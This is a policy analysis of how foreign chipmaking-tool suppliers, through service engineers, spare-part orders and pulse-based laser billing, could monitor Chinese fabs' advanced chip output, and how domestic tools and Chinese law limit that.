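# Monitoring Chinese Chip Plants Through Foreign Tool Servicing, Spare Parts and Telemetry, and How Domestic Tools End It

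## Why Chinese chip plants depend on foreign toolmakers

A fab, short for fabrication plant, is a factory that makes computer chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. Chinese fabs largely use machines from five foreign companies: ASML of the Netherlands, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. After delivery, these toolmakers install the machines, send engineers to repair and recalibrate them, supply spare parts and software, and in some cases read data from the machines over a network connection. Through this work they learn something about which machines are running, where, and how heavily they are used.

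Governments want the same information because it is hard to tell from outside how many advanced chips China makes, especially chips for artificial intelligence (AI). But toolmakers may lose access to this information. The United States and its allies already restrict some servicing and may ban more. Chinese firms are also making machines and parts to replace the foreign ones, and foreign toolmakers have no reason to visit plants to service Chinese machines that local engineers maintain.

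### How a wafer becomes chips

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers, which the fab builds one at a time, repeating much the same steps. A deposition machine lays a thin film, such as an insulator or a metal, over the whole wafer. A machine called the track then coats the film with photoresist, a liquid that reacts to light. The lithography machine, or scanner, projects the layer's pattern onto the resist, one small field after another. The track develops the resist so that it remains only where the film should stay, and an etcher removes the bare film, usually with a plasma (an electrically charged gas). Cleaning machines remove the leftover resist and stray particles. Measurement and inspection machines then check the width of the lines, look for defects and test whether the new layer lines up with the one beneath.

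*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, used sales data from the five big toolmakers and put their combined share of the world market at 80 to 85 per cent. ASML, one of the five, has about 83 per cent of the lithography market, while the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon are strongest in older kinds of scanner. Among the other four, Tokyo Electron makes tracks and competes with Lam Research in deposition, etching and cleaning, Applied Materials sells into nearly every step except lithography and tracks, and KLA specialises in measurement and inspection. Chinese toolmakers supplied 14 per cent of their home market in 2023, up from 6 per cent in 2020, but mostly outside lithography.

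### Printing fine lines without EUV

Lithography gets the most attention because it limits how small everything else can be. The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a formula in optics:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

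The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). In air, the numerical aperture (NA) cannot exceed 1. An immersion DUV scanner keeps a film of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which lets NA reach 1.35, and the resolution formula then gives a minimum of about 36 nm. ASML's product description *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* gives a resolution of 38 nm for this current immersion model, which is already close to the physical limit.

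Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners get past that limit with light of 13.5 nm, which prints a half-pitch of about 13 nm. A laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce the light, and the scanner steers it with mirrors because almost every material, including glass, absorbs it. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, describes this process and puts the price of a machine at $150 million to $400 million. Only ASML makes these scanners. The Dutch government blocked the first sale to China in 2019, under heavy American pressure, and has allowed none since.

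Chinese fabs make advanced chips with immersion DUV scanners. The finest wires on a "7 nm" chip (the name does not match any measurement on the chip) are about 40 nm apart, centre to centre. A single immersion exposure cannot place lines closer than about 76 nm, so fabs use multi-patterning, which divides one fine layer among several rounds of printing and etching. In the simplest version, the fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer with fresh resist, and prints the missing lines in between. The second exposure has to land within a few nanometres of its target, or the lines will touch. Another version needs fewer exposures. The fab prints a row of ridges, deposits a film over them, and etches the film away everywhere except on the ridges' side walls. It then removes the ridges, which leaves two lines for each ridge printed. A second round of deposition and etching gives four.

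Both versions take extra machine time, though the side-wall version moves much of the extra work from the scanner to the deposition and etching machines. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm chip and say a fab without EUV must double or quadruple about a dozen of them. They estimate that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does with EUV. Each extra exposure also adds a chance of error. For the next generation, 5 nm, they cite estimates that SMIC's process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, and that as few as 20 per cent of the chips on a wafer work.

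SMIC, the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, is China's largest contract chipmaker and was selling 7 nm chips by 2022. Its principal customer for advanced chips is Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers of the main computing die for the Ascend 910B. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, testified to the House that every Huawei AI chip, and every unit of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, is made with ASML immersion machines. That seems right for chips printed in China. But most of the Ascend processors that Huawei shipped in 2025 contained dies from a stock that TSMC had made in Taiwan, according to the American Enterprise Institute paper, so counting Ascend shipments would overstate how many of the dies were made in China.

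### Why a sale starts a long relationship

A scanner's precision drifts as the lens warms from the light passing through it, the laser ages, and the stage that carries the wafer wears. When a fab splits a layer between two scanners of the model most common in China, the machines have to match to about 2.5 nm. In etching and deposition machines, plasma erodes the parts inside the chamber, and films meant for wafers also build up on the walls. The fab's recipe, its confidential settings for a step, keeps giving the same result only if somebody keeps the machine in the same condition.

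ASML advertises a worldwide uptime of more than 97 per cent for the TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di, an older immersion scanner. That leaves at most about 11 days a year for repairs and planned maintenance together. The scanners need specialised servicing about every six months, according to an American Enterprise Institute paper, and ASML often does the work itself, on site in China. One of the seven repair centres that ASML highlighted in its 2024 annual report is in Beijing. The light sources come from Cymer in California, which ASML bought in 2013, but the main optics come from a single outside supplier, the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT. A Chinese fab that wants to repair a scanner on its own therefore has to replace Zeiss as well as ASML.

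Software and data also tie the fab to the toolmaker. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous author who says he has 30 years of experience in chip lithography, claims that ASML's scanners produce a stream of machine data that the fabs running them cannot see and that ASML uses to improve its designs. The author may overestimate the data's importance, since its value is central to his argument against a ban on servicing. It is easier to accept that toolmakers keep some diagnostic data to themselves.

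These arrangements last as long as the machines, which stay in use for many years. The earliest immersion scanners date from the 2000s. Estimates of the Chinese fleet begin with machines that arrived in 2012, which would now be in their fifteenth year. Used scanners are also resold, and ASML sold eight refurbished systems in the third quarter of 2026, so one toolmaker may service the same machine under two or three owners. American companies already need a licence to service machines in fabs that make advanced chips, so ASML and Tokyo Electron probably have most of the regular contact with those fabs.

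### How large the dependence is

The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese customers paid the five toolmakers $38 billion for machines and services in fiscal 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. That was 39 per cent of the five firms' worldwide revenue. The committee's figures imply that China provided about 42 per cent of Lam Research's revenue. By similar arithmetic, Tokyo Electron's sales to China were about $5.8 billion, out of roughly $13 billion in total.

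China's share of toolmakers' sales has fallen since, most sharply at ASML. China accounted for 41 per cent of ASML's system sales in 2024, 33 per cent in 2025, and 19 and 14 per cent in the first two quarters of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. Its share recovered to 23 per cent, or about €1.9 billion, in the third quarter. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects around 20 per cent for all of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026). At Applied Materials, China's share was 28 per cent in fiscal 2025, according to TrendForce, and 25 per cent in the quarter the company reported in November 2026.

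These toolmakers can earn a smaller share of their revenue from China without China depending on them any less. Applied's share fell from 29 to 25 per cent over a year in which its sales there rose about 35 per cent, to $2.64 billion a quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026). The share fell because sales elsewhere grew faster. The installed base, meaning all the machines already at work in China's fabs, is a better guide to China's dependence than these shares, which measure how much the toolmakers depend on China.

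Nobody has published an exact count of the immersion scanners among them. The Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, excluding imports by fabs that foreign companies run in China. About 270 of them belong to the NXT:1980i family, which can make 7 nm chips. @lithos_graphein puts the number in operation at about 350, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts it at more than 300. These estimates may all rely on the same few sources. Tom's Hardware cautioned that nobody can reproduce the CTS figures for the NXT:1980i family, about 90 machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, from ASML's published accounts. The 2024 figure has decent support, since ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide that year and company data given to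 the House committee show that 70 per cent, or about 90, went to China. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* gives a total of about 180 imported from 2021 to 2024, which fits the CTS count if it covers only immersion machines.

Import counts do not show how many of the scanners still run, as Tom's Hardware also noted, or which chips they make. The strictest export rules bar the newest immersion models from all of China, while older models are barred only to certain companies, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). A fab that makes ordinary 28 nm chips could therefore buy an NXT:1980i legally, and the machine could later move to a 7 nm line. A count of scanners gives only an upper limit on advanced production. Finding the actual figure requires knowing where each machine is and what it is used for, and outside the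 fab, the toolmaker's service staff are the people most likely to know.

Service income roughly indicates how much contact foreign toolmakers have with Chinese fabs. According to IO+, ASML is usually estimated to earn $1 billion to $1.5 billion from servicing in China, presumably per year. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that the ASML division that sells servicing and upgrades took in €3.29 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 alone. China would therefore account for roughly a tenth of the division's income. Applied Materials earned $1.9 billion from services and parts worldwide in its latest quarter. If China's share of that matched its 25 per cent share of total revenue, Chinese fabs would be paying Applied nearly $2 billion a year, though American licensing rules may well make the true figure lower.

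### Three reasons to measure Chinese chip output

An outsider might want to measure Chinese chip output for enforcement, intelligence or verification, and each needs different evidence. Enforcing export controls requires evidence about particular machines and customers, such as whether a scanner sold for 28 nm chips has gone to a plant that could not legally have bought it. That evidence must be specific enough to justify refusing a licence or bringing a case. For this purpose, the House committee recommended that toolmakers routinely inspect the fabs they sell to and fit suitable machines with location trackers. Intelligence work mainly needs totals and trends, which can have wide margins of error, and it does not require anyone's consent in China. Current estimates differ widely. For 2025, the US government put Huawei's own production at no more than 200,000 Ascend chips, while another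 analysis that the committee cites estimated 800,000 of the strongest model. Part of that gap probably comes from mixing chips made in China with chips assembled from the Taiwanese stock. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview from October 2026, the co-host Aqib Zakaria warned that "everyone's numbers are hazy" before giving his own.

Verification means checking that a state keeps to an agreed limit or declaration, using evidence that the state cannot easily fake. If China and the United States agreed to cap their output of AI chips, China would have consented to some form of measurement and could be required to keep machines connected or admit inspectors. Enforcement agencies and spies cannot count on such access. But both governments would have to accept the result. A service engineer's private tip might be very useful to an intelligence analyst but nearly useless for verification,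 because China could dismiss it and the United States might be unwilling to reveal its source. Enforcement can also interfere with verification. If toolmakers pass customers' data to an enforcement agency, Chinese fabs have a strong reason to cut the connection, and a later agreement could not then use it.

For any of these purposes, an outsider needs a monitoring channel, which is a regular contact through which to learn how a machine is used. The toolmakers have three. Service engineers visit the fab or help it remotely, and see the condition of the machines. Spare parts wear out with use, so a fab's orders carry some information about how hard its machines work. Telemetry is data that a machine records about its condition and operation and sends elsewhere. By late 2026, more than 37,000 Applied Materials process chambers, the sealed compartments in which its machines treat wafers, were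 using the company's AIx data platform worldwide, according to Zacks Equity Research's *AMAT Q4 Earnings Beat on Record Semiconductor Systems Sales* (2026).

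## What service engineers see

Service engineers do much of their work beside the machines. ASML's *Customer Support Engineer* advertises a post in Shenzhen that involves spending more than half the working time in the clean room, the filtered hall where the machines stand. The engineer reviews each machine's status, maintenance and running time with the customer daily. Only the Chinese half of the advert lists the duty of monitoring how customers use their equipment and supplying data about it. The advert does not specify who receives the data, which may go mainly to the customer.

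### The life of a machine

A toolmaker learns about a fab before the machine arrives. A scanner needs a floor that hardly vibrates, a steady temperature, very pure water, several gases and a large power supply, and its laser often stands on the floor below. The toolmaker usually has to send someone to check all this on site. That person learns the address and the exact position of the machine, and may notice how many more positions the fab has prepared. The fab does not have to say what it will make there, but it must declare a use for models that require an export licence.

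The toolmaker learns less from installation, because it built the machine and already has its serial number and configuration (the model, software version and purchased options). Its engineers do see the machine's surroundings when they connect the scanner to a track, usually one from Tokyo Electron, so staff from two toolmakers get to know the same part of the fab.

In acceptance tests, the engineers then measure overlay (how accurately one layer lands on the layer below), focus, the evenness of the light and the number of wafers exposed per hour. They can do most of this without seeing the customer's designs by using the toolmaker's own test masks, the glass plates that carry the pattern. But a fab that wants to split one layer between two scanners has to let the engineers measure both, so they learn which machines will work as a pair. A request for the tightest possible match may mean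 the fab uses multi-patterning, but it doesn't show which chips the fab makes, because makers of memory chips use multi-patterning too.

Engineers need to know how much a machine has worked to plan its maintenance. Scanners count the hours they run, the wafers they expose and the pulses their lasers fire. An engineer who reads the wafer counter in January and again in July can work out the number of wafer passes in between, where a pass is one trip of one wafer through the machine. This is probably the most useful thing an engineer sees for estimating output, and a fab would find it hard to withhold without harming the maintenance. But the counter combines all products into one total, and a wafer of 7 nm chips goes through scanners dozens of times, far more than a wafer of simple chips.

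Fabs have less room for secrecy when a machine breaks down. ASML's *Customer support* puts the cost of a stopped machine at thousands of euros a minute, so the fab has good reason to give the engineers what they ask for. They need the error log and fault history. If the fault appears only on some wafers, they may also need part of the recipe, such as the dose of light or the angles from which it strikes the mask. Lighting the mask from only two opposite sides is common for very dense parallel lines, so a lithography specialist who saw that setting could guess roughly how fine the layer's pattern was. A careful fab can avoid this by reproducing the fault on test wafers, or by giving the layer a meaningless code name.

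Repair visits can also expose what a fab would rather hide. PurePC's *Chińscy inżynierowie rzekomo uszkodzili maszynę litograficzną ASML DUV podczas próby inżynierii wstecznej* repeats an unconfirmed story from The National Interest about a broken DUV scanner in China. The ASML technicians who came to repair it supposedly found that Chinese engineers had taken it apart to copy it and could not put it back together. ASML has not commented and the story may be false, but that kind of damage would be hard to conceal from the people repairing the machine.

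An upgrade order gives the toolmaker an idea of whether the fab wants more speed or more precision, and the engineers measure the machine again afterwards. Moving a machine matters more for export enforcement, because Chinese groups have been able to reassign machines bought through their uncontrolled plants, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). If ASML still serviced such a machine after it changed buildings, its engineers would find a serial number they recognized at a new address. ASML sells relocation as a service, with its own installation engineers and rented tools. An owner could presumably hire another mover for an older DUV scanner, but would then have to restore its precision without ASML or call ASML in.

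The toolmaker is most likely to lose track of a machine at the end of its life. If nobody calls about a scanner for two years, it may have been scrapped, put in storage, or kept running by another service firm.

### What the toolmaker keeps on file

Engineers have to write much of this down. The Shenzhen post involves handover notes, work orders, field service reports, problem reports and monthly reports. ASML's advert for a *Customer Support Engineer* on Cymer equipment assigns each engineer a group of installed machines, with regular customer meetings and forecasts of what the machines will need. The toolmaker has to update its record of each machine's configuration after every repair and upgrade to avoid shipping the wrong parts. ASML also has a database of performance benchmarks, and software for finding lost productivity in customers' fabs.

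Service contracts that guarantee uptime create another record, because both sides must agree on how many hours the machine was available. Under SEMI E10, an industry standard, uptime is the share of planned hours a machine spends in production, on standby or in engineering work. A machine that needs five hours of repairs in a 168-hour week has an uptime of 97 per cent, whether it exposes wafers for 150 hours or for 50. An analyst estimating output would need the production hours behind the percentage. It is unclear how often Chinese fabs share them, since no service contract between a toolmaker and a Chinese fab appears to be public.

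Export rules give ASML a further reason to keep its files accurate. Its outgoing chief executive, Peter Wennink, told Reuters in 2024 that ASML could not use American content when servicing a limited number of its systems in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. To comply, ASML has to know which systems those are and avoid using American parts on them.

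A 2026 dispute over EUV scanners tested this kind of record. US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML he was concerned that one had reached China. ASML responded with a document that accounts for 314 machines in use and 26 retired ones, none of them in China, according to Jacobs's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* reports that the only EUV scanner SMIC ever bought is still in the Netherlands. ASML also argued that the machines need such constant servicing that nobody could move or run one without ASML knowing, according to DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026).

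The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported that many industry experts agreed a complete ASML machine was very unlikely to have gone to China. American officials remained suspicious but published no evidence. Even a complete list of machines may not convince a government that distrusts the company keeping it. The files on DUV scanners in China are probably weaker evidence, since ASML claimed constant oversight only of its EUV machines.

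### Scanners and etchers

In a large fab, ASML's engineers can be on site almost permanently, because a stopped scanner holds up every wafer waiting for it. Toolmakers usually spend less time on etching and deposition machines, because a fab has many more of them and its own technicians usually do the most frequent job, cleaning the chamber. They open the chamber after a set number of hours of plasma, wipe it down, replace the worn parts, pump the air out, check for leaks and run a few dummy wafers before production resumes.

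The toolmaker's engineers come for installation, upgrades and faults that the technicians cannot fix. They can read the machine's counters, but their visits may be months apart, so orders for parts may be a better guide to how heavily the machine is used. Tokyo Electron's division for parts, maintenance and modifications took in ¥626 billion worldwide in the year to March 2026, according to TrendForce. That figure combines parts with labour, so it can't be used to work out how often engineers visit. This lack of information makes advanced output harder to estimate, because side-wall multi-patterning relies heavily on these less frequently visited machines.

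### Who the engineers are

ASML had fewer than 500 employees in China in 2017 and more than 1,500 by August 2022, according to the South China Morning Post. Mao Qin, ASML's human resources director in China, later put the total at 1,700, more than half of them customer service engineers and about 400 technical developers (Yicai, *ASML Is Hiring in China as Dutch Chip-Making Gear Maker Expands*). The company planned to add about 300 people in 2026, including service and installation engineers (Liu, 2026, *ASML to Add 300 Staff in China This Year*). ASML's *Working in China* (2026) lists 12 customer support sites in mainland China. The sites serve foreign companies' fabs as well as Chinese ones.

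Mao's figures imply at least 850 service engineers. ASML had about 1,400 lithography and measurement machines in China in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, so there were fewer than two machines per engineer. Filling one post around the clock takes at least four people, so if all 850 worked in shifts, about 200 would be on duty at any moment, or one for every seven machines. That is enough to station engineers permanently at the biggest fabs, while small plants with a few old scanners probably see an engineer only when a machine needs work.

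ASML does not seem to publish the nationalities of these engineers. Most are probably Chinese, since the company recruits locally and pulled American staff away from Chinese customers in October 2022 (Pan, Cao and Qu, *ASML, Lam Research rush to pull US engineers out of China*). The Shenzhen post involves technology that American export rules control, and before they start, candidates need legal authorisation to see it.

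It is also unclear how ASML keeps EUV knowledge from its staff in China. Part of the separation is practical, because China has no ASML EUV machine to practise on and ASML's training centre in Shanghai teaches DUV lithography. Even so, Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, according to The Economist. Nobody has shown that any of them came from ASML's Chinese service teams. ASML replied that it cannot control where former employees work, but that they remain bound by confidentiality agreements and it has sometimes won in court over stolen trade secrets. Those agreements protect ASML's secrets. Engineers presumably owe customers a similar duty, which would restrict what ASML could pass to a government, but its terms do not seem to be public either.

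### Fabs that manage without the toolmaker

Toolmakers teach their customers to do more of the servicing themselves. The Shanghai centre trains customers' engineers alongside ASML's own to find faults and maintain the machines. ASML's *Customer Support Engineer 客户服务工程师(光刻)-杭州*, a job advert for Hangzhou, includes passing know-how to the customer among the support organisation's duties. Once a fab has its own trained crew, it can do the routine work itself and call ASML only for difficult faults. It can also hire the toolmaker's former employees.

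Christophe Fouquet, ASML's current chief executive, said at a Semafor event in November 2026 that ASML learns how its machines are actually running by servicing them itself. He guaranteed that if ASML had to stop, someone else would immediately service them under another brand, as 王 (2026) reported in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*. He added that this had already happened to some of his competitors' machines, and that the fabs using them were still running.

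Fouquet has a financial interest in this argument, because a ban would cost ASML its service income from China. He also did not name the machines. If they were etchers or deposition machines, which fabs already largely service on their own, they are weak evidence about scanners. TrendForce expects outside firms to struggle to fully replace the original maker in servicing high-end equipment, because of the equipment's precision components, proprietary software and process parameters. Fouquet and TrendForce could both be right if the scanners kept running but less precisely and with more downtime.

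Either way, the toolmaker would stop receiving reports. If ASML ever returned, it might recover some of the missing information from a cumulative counter, which would include the years ASML was away, provided nobody had reset the counter or replaced the computer that stores it.

### Escorts and secrecy law

Even a fab that depends on the toolmaker can limit what visiting engineers learn. It can escort them straight to one machine, ban phones and cameras, and hide the screens that show which wafers are waiting. There seems to be no public account of how strictly SMIC applies these limits. Resident engineers are harder to escort constantly, because they walk the same corridors for months, and they can roughly judge how busy the fab is.

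Chinese law restricts how engineers can share what they have seen. Since 2021 the criminal code has made it a specific offence to unlawfully supply trade secrets to foreign organisations, punishable by up to five years in prison, or longer in serious cases. The Data Security Law of the same year bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law widened the definition of espionage to cover documents and data that concern national security and interests, which could plausibly include the workings of an advanced chip line.

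These laws probably do not stop an engineer from sending ASML a fault report that the fab's service contract allows. The risk comes when the same facts reach a foreign government. An engineer who told Dutch or American officials that a scanner had moved to an advanced line could face prosecution. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese citizens to support state intelligence work, so Chinese officials could press an engineer to leave something out of a report without the toolmaker finding out. Verifiers would therefore need to back up a local engineer's report with evidence that the engineer could not alter.

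China recently introduced regulations that let it penalise foreign companies for complying with American sanctions or export controls, according to The Economist. If the toolmaker ASML reported on its customers because an American rule required it, China could penalise its business there, and the engineers who had seen the machines would be the employees easiest for the authorities to reach.

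## What spare parts reveal about use

A fab has to replace the parts its machines wear out, even if it keeps visiting engineers away from its production screens. If a part lasts for a known amount of work, the supplier can estimate how much work the machine did between replacements. The supplier can do this without entering the fab or knowing its recipes. But the method only works if the fab buys the part from that supplier at about the time it needs one.

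### Parts that wear and parts that age

The light in an immersion scanner comes from a laser with two gas-filled chambers. An electrical discharge between two electrodes makes the gas, mostly neon with a little argon and fluorine, give off a pulse of 193 nm light. Each discharge removes some metal from the electrodes, so a chamber wears out after a certain number of pulses. The light also damages the laser's optics, such as the chamber windows and the line-narrowing module, which lets through only a very narrow band of wavelengths.

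Laser makers therefore state the lifetimes of these parts in pulses. *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* (2018) describes a laser from Gigaphoton, the Japanese rival of ASML's laser subsidiary Cymer. New electrodes extended the life of its chamber from 60 billion to 70 billion pulses, and a new optical design extended that of its line-narrowing module from 60 billion to 110 billion.

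Other parts age even when the machine stands idle. Rubber seals harden, batteries run down, and the laser gas goes stale as its fluorine reacts with the chamber walls. Cymer's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2011, describes warranties that run for a set time on some types of part and for a set amount of use on others. An order for a part that ages shows only that somebody is still maintaining the scanner, but that is useful to know if the toolmaker had lost track of it.

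Orders for some of the scanner's other parts are harder to interpret. The main lens can last as long as the machine. The wafer table, which holds each wafer flat during exposure, wears slightly with every wafer, but ASML does not seem to publish how long it lasts.

### From pulses to wafer passes

A scanner does not light a whole field at once. It projects a thin band of light, the slit, and moves the wafer underneath. The laser has to fire from the moment the front edge of the field enters the slit until the back edge leaves it. In that time the wafer travels the length of the field plus the length of the slit, both measured along the direction of travel. This gives two formulas:

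pulses per pass = pulse rate × (field length + slit length) ÷ scan speed × fields per wafer

passes per chamber = chamber life ÷ pulses per pass

A laser chamber's pulse count can be converted into a rough number of wafer exposures. According to ASML, the laser on the NXT:1980Di fires 6,000 pulses a second and the largest field is 26 by 33 mm, scanned along its long side. By area, a 300 mm wafer has room for at most 82 such fields, but fabs also print incomplete ones around the edge, so 100 is a reasonable round number. ASML does not seem to publish the slit length or the scan speed. If they are 5 mm and 800 mm per second, each field needs a 38 mm scan (the field plus the slit), so the laser fires for 38 ÷ 800 = 0.0475 seconds, or 285 pulses. That makes 28,500 pulses for the whole wafer, so a chamber that lasted 50 billion pulses would have exposed wafers about 1.75 million times.

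The 50 billion figure is also an assumption, but published figures are similar. Cymer (2017) announced that its lasers could run for 40 billion pulses between services instead of 30 billion. The table converts these intervals and Gigaphoton's lifetimes into wafer passes at 28,500 pulses per pass.

| Part or interval | Billion pulses | Million wafer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Cymer service interval, older | 30 | 1.05 |
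| Cymer service interval, from 2017 | 40 | 1.40 |
| Gigaphoton chamber, older and newer | 60 and 70 | 2.11 and 2.46 |
| Gigaphoton line-narrowing module, older and newer | 60 and 110 | 2.11 and 3.86 |

Cymer's announcement can also be used to check the assumed speed and slit. It equated 30 billion pulses with seven to eight months of work at a high-volume fab, which on these inputs is 4,300 to 4,900 passes a day. When ASML (2015) shipped the first NXT:1980Di, it gave the scanner's throughput as 275 wafers an hour, or 6,600 a day. A busy scanner would therefore average 65 to 75 per cent of its maximum throughput, which is plausible for a machine that stops for maintenance and sometimes waits for wafers.

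The same figures set limits on the estimate of 28,500 pulses per pass. If a pass took fewer than about 19,000 pulses, those busy scanners would have had to exceed their maximum speed. The upper limit is about 79,000, because at 275 wafers an hour each wafer takes 13 seconds, and the laser cannot fire more pulses than that in the time. The true figure is probably much nearer the lower limit, since a figure near 79,000 would mean that busy fabs ran their scanners at only a quarter of top speed.

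Later chambers last longer still. Cymer (2020) said a new design let high-volume fabs run for about a year between scheduled services. That would be about 48 billion pulses at the older pace of about 4 billion a month.

The number of pulses per pass also depends on what the fab is printing. A layer that needs more light can force the scanner to move more slowly, and halving the speed doubles the pulses. Shorter fields waste more pulses at their edges, so printing 200 fields of half the length would take 32,250 pulses per pass, 13 per cent more. The laser also fires for calibration and on test wafers. Estimates for a single scanner seem likely to be off by tens of per cent, although many of these errors cancel when an analyst compares successive years at a fab that has not changed its products.

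Chamber orders are also infrequent. A supplier that gets one order a year for a scanner may learn of a rise in production many months late. A large fab's orders are spread over the year, so changes show up sooner. If a fab with 30 scanners replaced 30 chambers of a given type in one year and 20 in the next, its scanners probably made about 53 million passes in the first year and 35 million in the second. An advanced wafer makes dozens of passes, so the number of wafers is much smaller. The analyst has to count each type of chamber separately, because every pulse uses both of the laser's chambers, so an order for one of each does not mean twice the work.

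When parts last longer, a fab orders fewer of them, which can look like falling production. A fab that switched from the older Gigaphoton line-narrowing module to the newer one would eventually order 45 per cent fewer modules while making just as many chips. When Cymer introduced its XLR 800ix laser, more than 250 older lasers were already running with the new model's longer-lived parts, so an analyst would need to know which version of the parts each laser had.

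### Paying by the pulse

Laser makers do not have to infer use from parts, because they also sell service by the pulse. Cymer bills its OnPulse customers monthly for the pulses counted at each light source, according to ASML's 2025 annual report. A monthly invoice for 4 billion pulses would correspond to about 140,000 wafer passes. The supplier still has to estimate the pulses per pass, but not how long a chamber lasts or whether the fab is hoarding chambers. Both sides also have a reason to check the count, because the bill depends on it.

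Cymer's OnPulse program covered more than 900 of the company's 3,300 installed lasers in 2008, according to Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse LaserLife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources* (2008). Its coverage probably grew quickly after that. Between 2009 and 2011, Cymer's revenue from service contracts of all kinds rose from $123 million to $281 million, while its revenue from replacement parts and refurbishment sold separately fell from $116 million to $80 million.

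The number of lasers in China on such contracts does not seem to be public. Cymer is American, so the licensing rules on servicing may have ended the monthly pulse count at the 7 nm lines, where it would be most useful. Cymer also does not count pulses for every ASML scanner. Gigaphoton announced that ASML had certified its GT66A laser for the NXT:2050i, and it is unclear whether Gigaphoton bills Chinese fabs the same way.

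Outsiders can see much less in the published accounts. ASML's worldwide revenue from servicing and upgrades rose 26 per cent in 2025, which the company attributed partly to certain customers using their lithography machines more heavily. For China, it reports only total sales, €9.5 billion in 2025. Subtracting China's 33 per cent share of system sales leaves about €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrades, and there is no way to separate the parts, labour and pulses within that figure. Spare parts that ASML sold on their own brought in only 0.2 per cent of its revenue, or about €65 million worldwide, presumably because most parts reach fabs under service contracts.

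### Rings, liners and chucks

Etching and deposition machines have wear parts too. In an etching chamber, a ring of silicon, quartz or silicon carbide surrounds the wafer and keeps the plasma even out to the wafer's edge. The plasma eats into the ring as it etches the wafer. Liners protect the chamber walls, and technicians can often clean and recoat them several times. The chuck, which holds the wafer in place with an electric charge and controls its temperature, usually lasts much longer and may fail by accident, such as by cracking. In deposition chambers, much of the wear comes from the cleaning gas that strips unwanted film off the parts.

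Toolmakers do not seem to publish lifetimes for these parts, probably because so much depends on the recipe. For a ring, the calculation is:

passes per ring = ring life in plasma hours × 60 ÷ minutes of plasma per wafer

A ring that lasted 500 plasma hours would serve for 15,000 wafer passes if each wafer spent two minutes in the plasma, but only 6,000 if each spent five. Etching times vary a lot between steps, and the deep holes in memory chips take especially long, so to estimate passes from ring use, the supplier would need to know roughly what each chamber was doing.

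Rings, by contrast, wear out quickly. A chamber that ran its plasma half the time would use up a 500-hour ring in about six weeks, so a fab with 100 such chambers would need nearly 900 rings a year. A change in activity would show up in the orders within a couple of months. But rings are far easier to copy than laser chambers, and independent firms already sell them, so the parts whose orders would track production most closely are the easiest for the fab to buy elsewhere.

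### A part for a military institute

Shipping records can also show where parts go. In December 2025 the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur traced some parts using data on ASML's shipments, which the company does not publish. The data covered deliveries in 2024 to five Chinese customers. One was the 24th Research Institute of the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence group. Techzine reports that the institute claims in its brochures to house China's only national laboratory for military computer chips. In questions to the Dutch foreign ministry, which NOS (2025) published with the replies, Nieuwsuur said the institute had received a part for setting up a chip machine. Another customer was a Beijing subsidiary of SMIC.

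ASML replied that the list contained "older, generic parts and materials" that needed no licence, and that it never discusses customers. In correspondence that NOS (2025) released, it also argued that a supplier cannot judge for itself whether a Chinese chipmaker should fall under export controls. The ministry would not comment on individual companies. It said that every part is necessary for a machine to work but not every part is strategic, and that controls on parts that are easy to buy worldwide would be ineffective.

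The ministry's answers also show that a government may learn little from parts. The Dutch government could not reconstruct a fab's consumption of parts from its licences alone, because exporters do not need a licence for uncontrolled parts. They also do not have to report a suspected military use in China, because the European Union's arms embargo on China is only a political declaration, though the ministry said that companies often report it anyway. Even controlled goods can be shipped under a global licence, which covers many shipments up to a total value. In October 2025, 41 companies held 55 such licences for China. Some global licences name no recipients, exclude military users, and leave part of the checking to the exporter.

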